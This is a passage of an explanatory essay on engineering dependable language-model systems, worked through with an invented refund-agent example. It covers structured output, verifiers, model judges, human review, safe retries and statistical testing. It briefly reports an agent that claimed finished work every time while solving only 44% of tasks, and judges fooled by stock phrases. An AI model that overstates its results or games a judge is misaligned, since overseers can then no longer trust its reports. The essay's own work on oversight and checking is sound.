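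The difficulty is deciding what counts as "requests like last year's". The second model's 1% has to hold for the summaries that the first model writes. If the shop replaces the first model, the summaries change, and the shop has to measure the unchanged second model again. The queue formulas also depend on assumptions, but only a few, and the shop can test them with a clock. Nobody has a complete list of the features of a letter that affect a language model's decision. Since deployers don't control what users ask, Stoica and colleagues recommend measuring performance at launch and watching for any decline.

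### Output that fits a schema

Since 2024, the most successful abstraction for language models has been structured output. A developer writes a schema that lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of value in each. The provider's software then makes the model's output fit the schema. The shop's schema might require a field called "decision" containing either "approve" or "refuse", and a field called "amount" containing a number, so that its payment software can read every answer.

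OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how this works. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which texts are valid. After each token, it uses the rules to find every token that could come next. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, a step known as masking, and draws from the rest. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token *i* in that set is

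*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ / Σⱼ∈A *p*ⱼ

*ChopChop* (2025) gives the general condition that the text so far must always have some continuation that would satisfy the constraint. A method is sound if everything it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can produce every text that does.

Soundness concerns only the form of the answer. Suppose the refund agent reads a vague letter and assigns its next token a 30% probability of being "approve", 20% of being "refuse" and 50% of being "unclear". The schema doesn't allow "unclear", so masking removes it and rescales the other two to 60% and 40%. The payment software then receives a valid decision on a case that the model would most likely have called unclear. The shop can fix this by adding "unclear" to the schema, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

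Language models can follow a required output format very reliably. In OpenAI's tests, training alone got GPT-4o to match complicated schemas 93% of the time, and masking raised this to 100%. Masked output can still fail to match, for example when an answer reaches the length limit before it is finished. In a more recent test of extracting data from web pages, *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 matched the schema in 98.8% of completed calls.

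Models are much less reliable at getting the values right than at fitting the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in their answers with the correct one. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, fitted the schema 99% of the time, but about 80% of its values were right, and it got every value right in 47% of its answers.

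Those scores understate what the models can do. Singh and colleagues required exact matches, so "United States" scored zero when the expected answer was "American", and they switched off reasoning wherever they could. They also work for a company whose own model was in the comparison. But even a generous correction would leave a large gap between the rates of valid and correct answers.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports a small experiment with five small models and 14 tasks. Masking made every answer valid, but not always correct. When a model had written a price as text instead of a number, masking fixed the mistake. But when a task called for a web search followed by an e-mail, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without masking, because the schema accepted a single request. Another model requested both, but the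 body of its e-mail contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Masking can even make answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion weights to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All 200 answers fit the required format both when the prompt merely described it and when software enforced it by masking, but the number of correct answers fell from 183 to 96 with masking. Nearly all the mistakes were wrong durations, such as a 30-minute meeting booked for 180 minutes. Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and putting the answer into the required format afterwards. In another test, masking made one of the three small models more accurate, and none of Ray's models had more than 3 billion weights, so large models probably wouldn't lose the same amount of accuracy.

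Researchers are also trying to constrain the meaning of a model's output. When a model writes code, software can mask any token that would lead to a type error, such as text where a number belongs. *AGDecode* (2026) notes that this ensures only one property of the program, and that such methods are slower and more complex than those that check form.

### Typed tools

Agents use schemas mainly to call tools. A tool's schema might require an order number and an amount, each with a stated type. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, gives developers a common way to describe tools, so an agent can use tools that the agent's makers have never seen.

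Interfaces to payment software work as contracts on the tool's side, because the software is ordinary code that behaves as described. The agent is less reliable, because it can format a call correctly and still get it wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of correctly formatted tool calls by 15.5 percentage points but its accuracy by only 5.5 points. The Llama and Mistral models tested already formatted every call correctly, and the schema did not improve their accuracy.

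A narrower interface allows fewer kinds of mistakes. If an agent issuing refunds supplies only an order number, and the payment software looks up the price, the agent can't get the amount wrong. It can still choose the wrong order or grant a refund the customer isn't entitled to.

### Compiled prompts and compound systems

DSPy, a programming framework that Omar Khattab and colleagues released in 2023, replaces handwritten prompts with something closer to code. The developer declares a signature, which names a step's inputs and outputs, as *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) explains. The shop's signature might take a letter and a policy and return a decision. DSPy turns the signature into a prompt. An optimiser then tries different instructions and worked examples, and keeps the ones that score highest on a set of test cases, by a measure the developer chooses.

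In Stoica and colleagues' terms, the test cases and the measure form a solution specification, and the software searches for a prompt that satisfies it. When the provider withdraws a model, the shop can keep its signature and run the optimiser again on the replacement. This is an advantage over a prompt that somebody spent months adjusting by hand.

The method can also work with relatively few trial runs. *GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser that rewrites prompts after analysing earlier attempts. Stoica and Zaharia helped to develop it. With this optimiser, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 38.6% on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, after 678 trial runs. With reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, it scored 35.9% after 24,000. Reinforcement learning did better on a set of competition mathematics problems. All these figures come from GEPA's developers.

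The comparison between DSPy and a compiler has limits. An ordinary compiler preserves a program's meaning on whichever processor it targets, whereas a prompt optimiser looks for a high average score. A score of 38.6% is far from a guarantee that the program meets its specification. The shop must also write the test cases, so it has to decide what counts as a correct refund.

Compound systems combine language models with search tools, databases and other ordinary software. Stoica and colleagues describe several ways to let people question a database in English. A model can translate the question into SQL, the standard query language, and leave the rest to an existing query engine. At the other extreme, the model can do everything itself. When the model only translates, it is the only unpredictable component, and a programmer can read and test the query it produces. The result may still be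 wrong even if the engine runs the query correctly. For example, if a manager asks how many customers the shop had last year, the model might write a query that counts everyone with an account instead of everyone who bought something.

Building with several components also creates new ways for a system to fail. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner accounts and found that many failures blamed on the model started elsewhere in the system. Improving one layer often failed to improve the final result, either because another component was limiting the system or because the next component had adapted to the old one's behavior. Firm contracts between components would help engineers tell these cases apart.

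### Specification-driven coding

In specification-driven coding, a developer first writes down what a program should do, usually in English. An agent turns this into a plan, then into code and tests, and the developer reviews each stage. GitHub and Amazon released tools for this in 2025.

This approach has an important advantage for dependability because it produces ordinary software. If the shop uses an agent to write its refund program, the agent's randomness affects the program only during development. The finished program makes the same decision on identical requests, whereas an agent that decides each refund itself can make a new mistake every time. Staff can also test the program like any other.

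Ambiguous prompts remain a problem. Stoica and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a program that counts how often the word "The" occurs in a file. The program also counted "the", although the capital letter suggested that the user didn't want this. Adding one sentence to the prompt fixed this. They propose having a model write many versions of a program and showing the user an input on which the versions disagree, so that the user can see what the specification left out.

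They also suggest having a model write both the program and its tests from the same description, because the two are unlikely to be wrong in a way that lets the program pass. This is too optimistic where the description is ambiguous. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes while working separately, and a model that takes "within 30 days" to mean 30 days from delivery when writing the program will probably do the same when writing the tests.

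### Dijkstra's objection to programming in English

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the idea of programming in natural language in a 1978 note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He thought formal notation was a privilege, though many people saw it as a burden on computer users. Formal texts have to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native languages. He added that mathematics had stagnated for as long as mathematicians wrote it in words. He also warned that the total amount of work isn't fixed when some of it moves from people to machines, because communicating across the new interface is work too.

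Language models produce working programs from short English descriptions every day, mostly because they fill the gaps in those descriptions with sensible conventions they learned in training. Human programmers have always started from English too.

Dijkstra's point about precision still holds. If a description leaves a question open, someone or something has to settle it later. In specification-driven coding, the model settles it in code, where the developer can see and correct the choice. A refund agent that works directly from an English policy settles it again for every customer, and there is no formal text to inspect. Dijkstra's objection is therefore much stronger against prompts that run a service than against prompts that produce a program.

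### Leaky abstractions

The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2002 that all non-trivial abstractions leak, meaning that details they are supposed to hide sometimes affect the user anyway. One of his examples was SQL. Some databases answered a query much faster if the programmer added a condition that the others already implied. To understand why, the programmer had to know something about the optimiser. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save programmers time in their work, but that programmers still have to learn what the abstractions hide.

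If every abstraction leaks, the leaks alone can't disqualify language models. The effect of a leak matters more. The SQL leak added time but didn't change the result. When an internet connection fails, the program using it gets a delay or an error message. With language models, the leak changes the result, usually without a signal, as when a customer's irrelevant remark changes a refund decision.

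Structured output is also a leaky abstraction. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that failures with this feature are rarer but more catastrophic, because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. A developer couldn't explain this from the contract alone, but one who knows about masking can guess that the software has removed the tokens the model would have used to stop or change course.

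### When a change of tone alters the facts

Contracts are most useful when one property can change without affecting the others, as when a database gets a new query optimiser but returns the same results. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tests whether a language model's tone can change without affecting its accuracy.

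Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models and had the models' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the new replies and compared each with its original on factual and medical questions. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The increase grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief along with their question, and it was also larger when users said they were sad.

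As a control, two of the models also received training in a cold style on the same conversations. They did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself did not cause the extra mistakes. Warm replies were shorter, but an effect of 7 points remained after allowing for length. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports more than 400,000 responses in total. The models date from 2024, and companies may train for warmth more carefully than the researchers did, so newer chatbots may not lose as much accuracy.

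A company that relied on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would have concluded that it had changed only the models' tone. Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on those tests, and the fifth got worse on only one.

Instructions had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues told two unmodified models to be warm, and errors rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. If the shop adds "be warm and understanding" to its refund agent's prompt, the agent might become more likely to accept a customer's mistaken claim about the return period. The study didn't test refunds, but the shop would be unwise to assume that the instruction affects only politeness.

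Non-local effects like this also occur in badly organised software, and engineers check for them by rerunning all their tests after every change. This helps the shop if its tests include sad customers who are wrong about the policy. But the builder of a query engine can concentrate on the results that an optimiser could affect, whereas the shop has no comparable way to tell which decisions a change of tone might alter. The query engine also has separate code for parsing and optimising, while a language model uses the same weights for tone and facts.

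### Tasks that nobody can specify

A deeper objection to the argument for specifications is that people often use language models because they can't write a specification. If the shop could state exactly which letters describe a product that arrived damaged, it could write an ordinary program to sort them. It uses a language model because customers describe damage in too many ways to list, though staff recognise it when they read it. Stoica and colleagues concede that some tasks are inherently ambiguous. A person who asks for a poem, for example, may not know what a good one looks like until they read it.

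A partial specification is often enough. The shop can't define a good reply to an angry customer, but it can require that the reply promise no more than the policy allows. Stoica and colleagues mention a Chevrolet chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1. A minimum price would have prevented this. The shop can also separate the steps that have exact rules from those that need judgement, using ordinary code to count the days since delivery and the model only to read the letter.

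For the remaining judgement, the shop can use its staff as the standard. If two experienced employees read the same letters separately and agree on 95% of them, the shop could require the model's answers to match each employee's about as often as the employees' answers match each other. This is a usable contract, but the shop can't use it to certify 99.9% accuracy, because it hasn't settled the right answer for one letter in 20. A more capable model doesn't remove that limit. Someone has to decide the disputed cases and add them to the policy.

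### The comparison with human organisations

Companies, hospitals and armies run on instructions that are at least as vague as most prompts. "Let's meet at the market hall at 7" doesn't specify which stall or whether 7 is in the morning or evening, but people still meet. If dependable organisations can consist of fallible people following ambiguous instructions, it seems unfair to demand exact specifications before trusting a language model.

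Stoica and colleagues describe how people handle ambiguous requests. People ask questions when they are confused, and they remember similar tasks, so someone who buys the milk every week knows which kind to get. They also know each other's habits, and would assume that a friend who gets up late and says "seven" means seven in the evening. Engineers can give agents some of these abilities. A harness can supply a record of earlier cases, and a shop can let its agent send questions to customers or staff.

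A new clerk who doesn't understand the returns policy usually notices and asks the manager. The comparison fails here because most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on customer service could not identify which of their answers were wrong. People are often overconfident too, but a manager learns within weeks which clerk to watch and can still use that knowledge next month. A provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so what users have learned about its mistakes may no longer apply.

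Different clerks also misread a policy in different ways, so their disagreements reveal unclear wording. If one model handles every refund, it may apply the same misreading to all of them, with no colleague to object. Clerks can also lose their jobs if they keep paying invalid refunds, which gives them a reason to be careful that a model lacks.

Organisations don't tolerate much ambiguity where mistakes have serious consequences. Soldiers use the 24-hour clock so that an order for 11:00 can only mean the morning, and hospitals write standard procedures for routine work. They write these specifications down even though their people could ask for clarification.

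## Checking outputs and limiting reliance on the model

A mistaken refund decision costs the shop very little if another component catches it before the shop sends the money. Many engineers therefore expect the model to stay unreliable, and build the system so that its outputs take effect only after something more trustworthy has checked them. This checking component, called a verifier, can be a proof checker, a set of tests, a rule, a second model or a person.

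An agent's own report can't replace an outside check. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs of coding agents using four models. One model submitted finished work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

### When a check helps

Three numbers determine how much a check helps. The first is the generator's error rate, *e*. The others describe the verifier, which accepts a share *f* of the bad outputs and rejects a share *r* of the good ones. Among the outputs it accepts, the share that are still wrong is

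*ef* / (*ef* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose the refund agent gets 10% of decisions wrong, and the verifier accepts 20% of the bad decisions and rejects 5% of the good ones. Of 1,000 decisions, the verifier accepts 20 bad ones and 855 good ones, so 2.3% of the decisions that take effect are wrong. Staff review the other 125 and find that 45 were right.

The check multiplies the odds that an accepted decision is right by (1 − *r*)/*f*, where *r* is the share of good decisions it rejects and *f* is the share of bad ones it accepts. Here, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 43 to 1. A verifier that accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate is therefore useless, however many it rejects. To reduce the final error rate to 0.1% while still rejecting 5% of good decisions, the shop would need a verifier that accepts less than 0.9% of bad ones.

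The harness could also ask the model again whenever the verifier rejects an answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer. If a share *a* of attempts are both correct and accepted, and a share *s* are accepted at all, then with up to *N* attempts it is

(*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

With the shop's numbers, one attempt gives 85.5%, two give 96.2% and three give 97.5%. More attempts cannot raise the figure above 97.7%, because 2.3% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had already described this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

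A model keeps failing on the same requests, but the formula assumes that every request is equally difficult. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solves a problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

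### GPT-4 and the blocks

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a planner lists the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses it as the running example in a review of how systems can cope with a model's mistakes. The review draws on an experiment from *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), in which GPT-4 attempted 100 of these puzzles. In two of the three set-ups, GPT-4 revised its plan until a verifier accepted it or 15 rounds had passed.

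| Verifier | Valid final plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (first plan only) | 40 |
| GPT-4 itself | 55 |
| VAL, a program that checks each move against the rules | 88 |

Since VAL accepts exactly the valid plans, *f* and *r* are both zero. A robot connected to this system would never have carried out an invalid plan, but in the other 12 cases it would have had no plan at all. GPT-4 also got stuck on particular puzzles. If its chance of success had been 40% in every round, it would have failed on fewer than one puzzle in 2,000.

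As a judge, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. Samani and Atkeson calculate that 100 such checks would prevent seven invalid plans from running and lose one good plan. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a bad output does damage *D*, a check costs *c*, and rejecting a good output costs *R*, checking pays when

*e*(1 − *f*)*D* > *c* + (1 − *e*)*rR*

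With GPT-4's judgements, a check pays for itself when 0.07*D* > *c* + 0.01*R*, where *D* is the damage a bad plan does, *c* is the cost of a check and *R* is the cost of a lost plan. If a check costs ten cents and a lost plan costs a dollar, the damage must exceed about $1.57.

The figure of 38 out of 45 overstates how poorly GPT-4 judged plans. Valmeekam and colleagues scored only the final plans, and the revisions stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted one, so the count omits most of the invalid plans it caught. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a much lower rate of accepting invalid plans in a larger test, where a model accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones. (The paper's overall accuracy figure, 71.8%, is lower than those counts imply.) When the researchers disguised the puzzle's terms, the model rejected 100 of 103 valid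 plans. A verifier's error rates therefore apply only to the kind of input on which they were measured.

### Newer models and the hybrid view

Models have become far better planners since these 2023 results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results on 360 new planning tasks, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the standard test used in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. On the 45 Blocksworld puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 and the best conventional program solved 29. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152.

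Models may also be getting better at checking themselves. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) argues that a model can improve its plans without an external verifier if the prompt makes it check each action's preconditions against the current state.

Results like these bear on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's long-standing argument that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic software, which manipulates explicit rules and facts. In the strongest version of his case, a network trained on examples only approximates a rule and may depart from it on an unusual input, whereas a program that states the rule applies it to every input. Supporters of this hybrid view can point to AlphaGeometry, a 2024 Google DeepMind system that solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. A language model suggested points and lines to add to the diagram, and a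 symbolic engine worked out what followed. Salesforce says in *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* that its agent became dramatically more reliable after engineers moved arithmetic, scheduling and constraint solving out of the model and into ordinary code.

Corrêa and colleagues' results count against the claim that a system needs symbolic parts to *find* a plan, but the evidence is mixed even among recent models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 did much better with a formal planner than alone, reaching 100% on three of four sets of tasks. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without the planner.

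The case for using symbolic components as checkers has held up better. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with the validator VAL and discarded the ones that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved, and without a validator a user could not have told its valid plans from its invalid ones. Conventional planners also solve many of these tasks in seconds on a single processor, so a business whose problem suits such a planner has little reason to use a language model for the planning itself.

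### Six ways to rely less on a model

Samani and Atkeson list six ways a system can change how much it relies on a model, and checking is one of them. The examples from the refund service are invented.

| Way | What the system decides | In the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Whether the model or another source does the job | Staff decide claims above $500 |
| Influence | How much weight the model's output gets | A fraud score counts alongside the agent's opinion |
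| Invocation | When to ask the model | Code settles unopened returns and asks the agent about the rest |
| Oversight | Whether to check an output before using it | A second check covers every refund to a new customer |
| Persistence | Whether an output already in use stays in use | Staff withdraw a reply template the agent wrote |
| Latitude | Which options the model may choose from | The agent can approve, refuse or refer, but can't set the amount |

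Each of these measures depends on something besides the model. The shop needs to keep some staff to handle large claims and use other software to enforce limits on the agent's options.

The system can adjust its reliance on the agent as evidence comes in, but a shop that stops checking because the agent has done well will not notice if the agent gets worse, for example after the provider updates the model. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample. They found only a few studies that compare adjustable with fixed reliance, mostly about optimisation and robots. The results favour adjustable reliance but provide little evidence about customer service.

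KnowNo, a robot planner in the review, shows how a system can limit risk when no reliable check exists. The model scores several possible actions. Developers use examples with known answers to set a threshold that the correct action's score passes in, say, 95% of cases. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person. The method works even if the scores don't separate good actions from bad ones well, but the robot then has to ask more often. The 95% is an average over cases like the examples, so a shop using this method couldn't rely on it if customers started sending a new kind of request.

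### Proof

Formal proof is the strongest check. A programmer states in a mathematical language what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program does it for every possible input. A language model can write both the program and the proof, because the checker, a small piece of ordinary software, rejects a wrong proof regardless of who wrote it.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models could produce verified programs from more than 12,000 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 27% in Lean, which requires the model to write more of the proof. The tasks differed between languages, so the gap isn't due only to the tools. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, and today's models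 probably do better.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this approach from programs to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm per year. The proof can concern a plan or program that the neural network has produced, so nobody has to understand the network itself.

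The proposal depends on the quality of the world model. A useful one is easy to write for refunds, because what it has to describe is mostly a database. The shop could prove that its software never pays more than the purchase price and never pays twice for one order, but not that a product arrived damaged, since no formula connects a customer's letter to the state of a parcel. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build better world models, but people would still have to decide whether a model of something like a hospital is close enough to reality, because a proof can't establish that.

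A proof covers only what somebody specified. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three such systems and found 16 bugs. These came from false assumptions, mostly about the unverified software that the verified parts depended on. If a model writes the specification as well as the program, it may also state a weaker requirement than the user intended and then prove that the program meets it.

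### Tests

Tests check a program on selected inputs, so a wrong program can pass if none of those inputs triggers the mistake. Iyengar found that a larger share of wrong programs pass the tests when a more capable model wrote them. A strong model's wrong program often fails on only a few inputs, which the tests may not include.

Tests also reject good programs. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming tasks with tests. OpenAI paid engineers to remove faulty tasks from it in 2024. In February 2026 the company audited 138 of the remaining tasks and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI chose these tasks because models often failed them, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. But the audit alone found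 about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a similar but harder set.

A company that has an agent write its software could have the agent write the tests too. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checking programs that models wrote for agents' tasks. In one batch of 222, between 68 and 75 rejected every answer, right or wrong, and these caused about 94% of all the false rejections. Testing a checker on a single answer known to be correct is enough to expose this fault, but it is harder to spot checkers that accept wrong answers.

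### Rules on actions

A rule can limit what a decision can do without judging whether the decision is right. In *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production*, Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a customer who wants a new shipping address on account 123. A typing error in the support ticket leads the agent to change account 132, and the database reports success because the agent has permission to edit any account. Jones recommends that the model only propose actions, and that a separate policy service compare each proposal with what the customer approved. The system can also issue a permission that allows one change to one field of account 123 and then expires.

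Such a rule is as certain as a proof within its narrow scope. If the payment software blocks any refund above $100, no wording in a customer's letter can make the agent pay out $5,000. But the rule still lets through every mistaken refund of $99, so rules are better at limiting the size of a loss than at reducing the number of mistakes.

### Model judges

Developers use a second language model to check outputs when they have no better verifier, because it can check almost anything, including the tone of a reply. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that model judges tend to accept outputs they should reject. One judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its test used artificially corrupted answers, which may have been easier to detect.

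Suppose the refund agent, with its 10% error rate, had a judge with one of these two sets of error rates.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among those accepted | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Decisions sent to staff | 21% | 45% |

With the strict judge the shop makes very few mistakes, but its staff handle nearly half the requests.

Customers may also try to fool the judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as answers 80.6% of the time on average, and that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, accepted them 6.0% of the time. Those models are old, but a shop whose judge reads customers' text should test for such tricks.

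The judge should differ from the model it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models with at most 72 billion parameters and measured how much more accurate the answers the judge accepted were than all the answers the checked model gave. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers but no better at checking their own, because they tended to accept reasoning that resembled their own.

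Requiring several judges to approve each decision helps less than it seems to, because judges share mistakes, as voting models do, and each extra judge rejects some more good decisions. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were approved by at least six of eight judges. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore advises testing a judge on mistakes the generator has made. A judge may catch every mistake an engineer invents for the test and still miss the ones the generator tends to make.

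### Human review

Human reviewers can check things that no program can, and they can ask the customer a question. But they tire, and they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) measured the effect of rarity using a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

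Reviewing refunds differs from searching images, but refund reviewers may also miss a larger share of the agent's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer. If the agent has a 1% error rate and reviewers miss 30% of its mistakes, the shop would still pay about three wrong refunds per 1,000. The shop could counter this by slipping known mistakes into the queue, which keeps reviewers alert and measures how many they miss.

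Review must also be able to stop an action. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where a rejected action remains possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. The shop has no effective gate if refunds go out automatically after an hour, whether or not anyone has looked at them.

### When a tool call goes wrong

Verifiers usually check an output before it takes effect. Agents also need checks afterwards, because an action can succeed even when the agent gets an error message. Suppose the refund agent sends the bank a payment request, the bank pays, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent sends the request again, the customer gets two refunds.

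*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a harness that responds to an unclear response by checking whether the intended change has happened before it retries. If the change has happened, the harness reports success. If it clearly hasn't, the harness tries again. If the answer is still unclear, the harness waits and checks again.

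In simulations with many faults, agents that retried blindly performed some action twice in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on another. Both figures fell to 20% for agents that checked before retrying. In a separate test, agents that checked but never retried did at least as well as those that checked and retried, succeeding in about 80% of runs compared with about 72%. The study used one small model, two simple tasks and 25 runs per condition, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

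The harness also attached a key to each request to prevent duplicates. It computed the key from the request's contents, which doesn't solve the problem with reworded requests that Wang and colleagues described. The shop can avoid this problem by basing the key on the order number.

Long jobs need a record that survives a crash. With durable execution, the harness records each external action it intends to take, then records the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, its replacement finds an intended action with no recorded result. Jarmak explains that no design removes this gap entirely. The replacement has to repeat the request under the same identity, and the outside system must either recognise the repeat or leave the case for a person to resolve.

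Undoing an action is the last resort, and it works only for some actions. Staff can restore a deleted record from a backup but can't unsend an e-mail. The shop can make more actions reversible, for example by holding refunds for a few hours before the bank sends them. Backups must also be stored where the agent can't access them. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent had access to both a database and its recovery data.

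### Policies learned from past failures

A harness can also step in while the agent is working. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) studies runtime policies, which are short instructions or refusals that the harness issues when an agent reaches a state that has led to failure before. In one task, an agent set up a server, confirmed that it responded, and finished, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended. Under the policy for this case, when the agent is about to stop, the harness tells it to restart the server independently of the session and test it again.

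Agarwal and Jain ran three versions of GPT-5.6 twice on each of 87 command-line tasks. Sol, the strongest version, succeeded both times on 64.4% of the tasks without policies and 73.6% with them. The share it solved at least once barely changed, from 86.2% to 87.4%. The policies made Sol more consistent on tasks it could already solve, but raised the cost by 47.7%.

A smaller experiment with Terra, the middle version, tested whether the content of the policies mattered. On 14 tasks, Terra succeeded in 61% of attempts with the real policies and 39% without any. It succeeded in 36% when the harness interrupted at the same moments with generic advice to review the work. Telling Terra to always verify its work also made no difference. This supports the view that specific checks can help much more than general requests to be careful.

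The evidence is still limited. The difference between the real policies and the generic interruptions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.061). Agarwal and Jain wrote the policies after studying failures on the same set of tasks, so the results don't show how well the policies would prevent failures on new tasks. The two also founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that runs the policies. Even with policies, Sol failed at least once on more than a quarter of the tasks.

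### Tasks without a cheap check

All these methods work best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A program can check a plan for 477 blocks in a moment, however long the plan took to find. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematical and logical problems. On a question of fact, a judge without the correct answer has nothing to compare the response with.

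Even in mathematics, an easy automatic check may test the wrong thing. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with human marking and found that the automatic scores were too high no matter how many answers the models generated. The gap between automatic and human scores was larger on harder problems.

The shop can sometimes create a check by changing the process. If it pays refunds only after a warehouse worker has inspected the returned product, nobody has to judge from a letter whether the product was damaged. But customers wait longer, and some products aren't worth sending back. A lawyer who asks a model whether a contract will hold up in court can't create a similar check, because the only conclusive one is a lawsuit.

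## What testing can prove about a system nobody can read

When people can't easily check a system's work, they have to judge it by its record. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on 1,000 old requests with known answers, and the agent gets all of them right. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because the test may not have included a request it would get wrong. The shop can use statistics to put an upper limit on that rate without knowing how the agent works.

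### The rule of three

If the agent gets each request wrong with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* requests without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

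*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a shop whose agent handles 1,000 requests without a mistake can say with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 0.3%. An agent with a higher rate would have made at least one mistake in more than 95% of such tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Requests needed without a failure | Time at 10,000 refunds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 11 days |
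| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.6 months |
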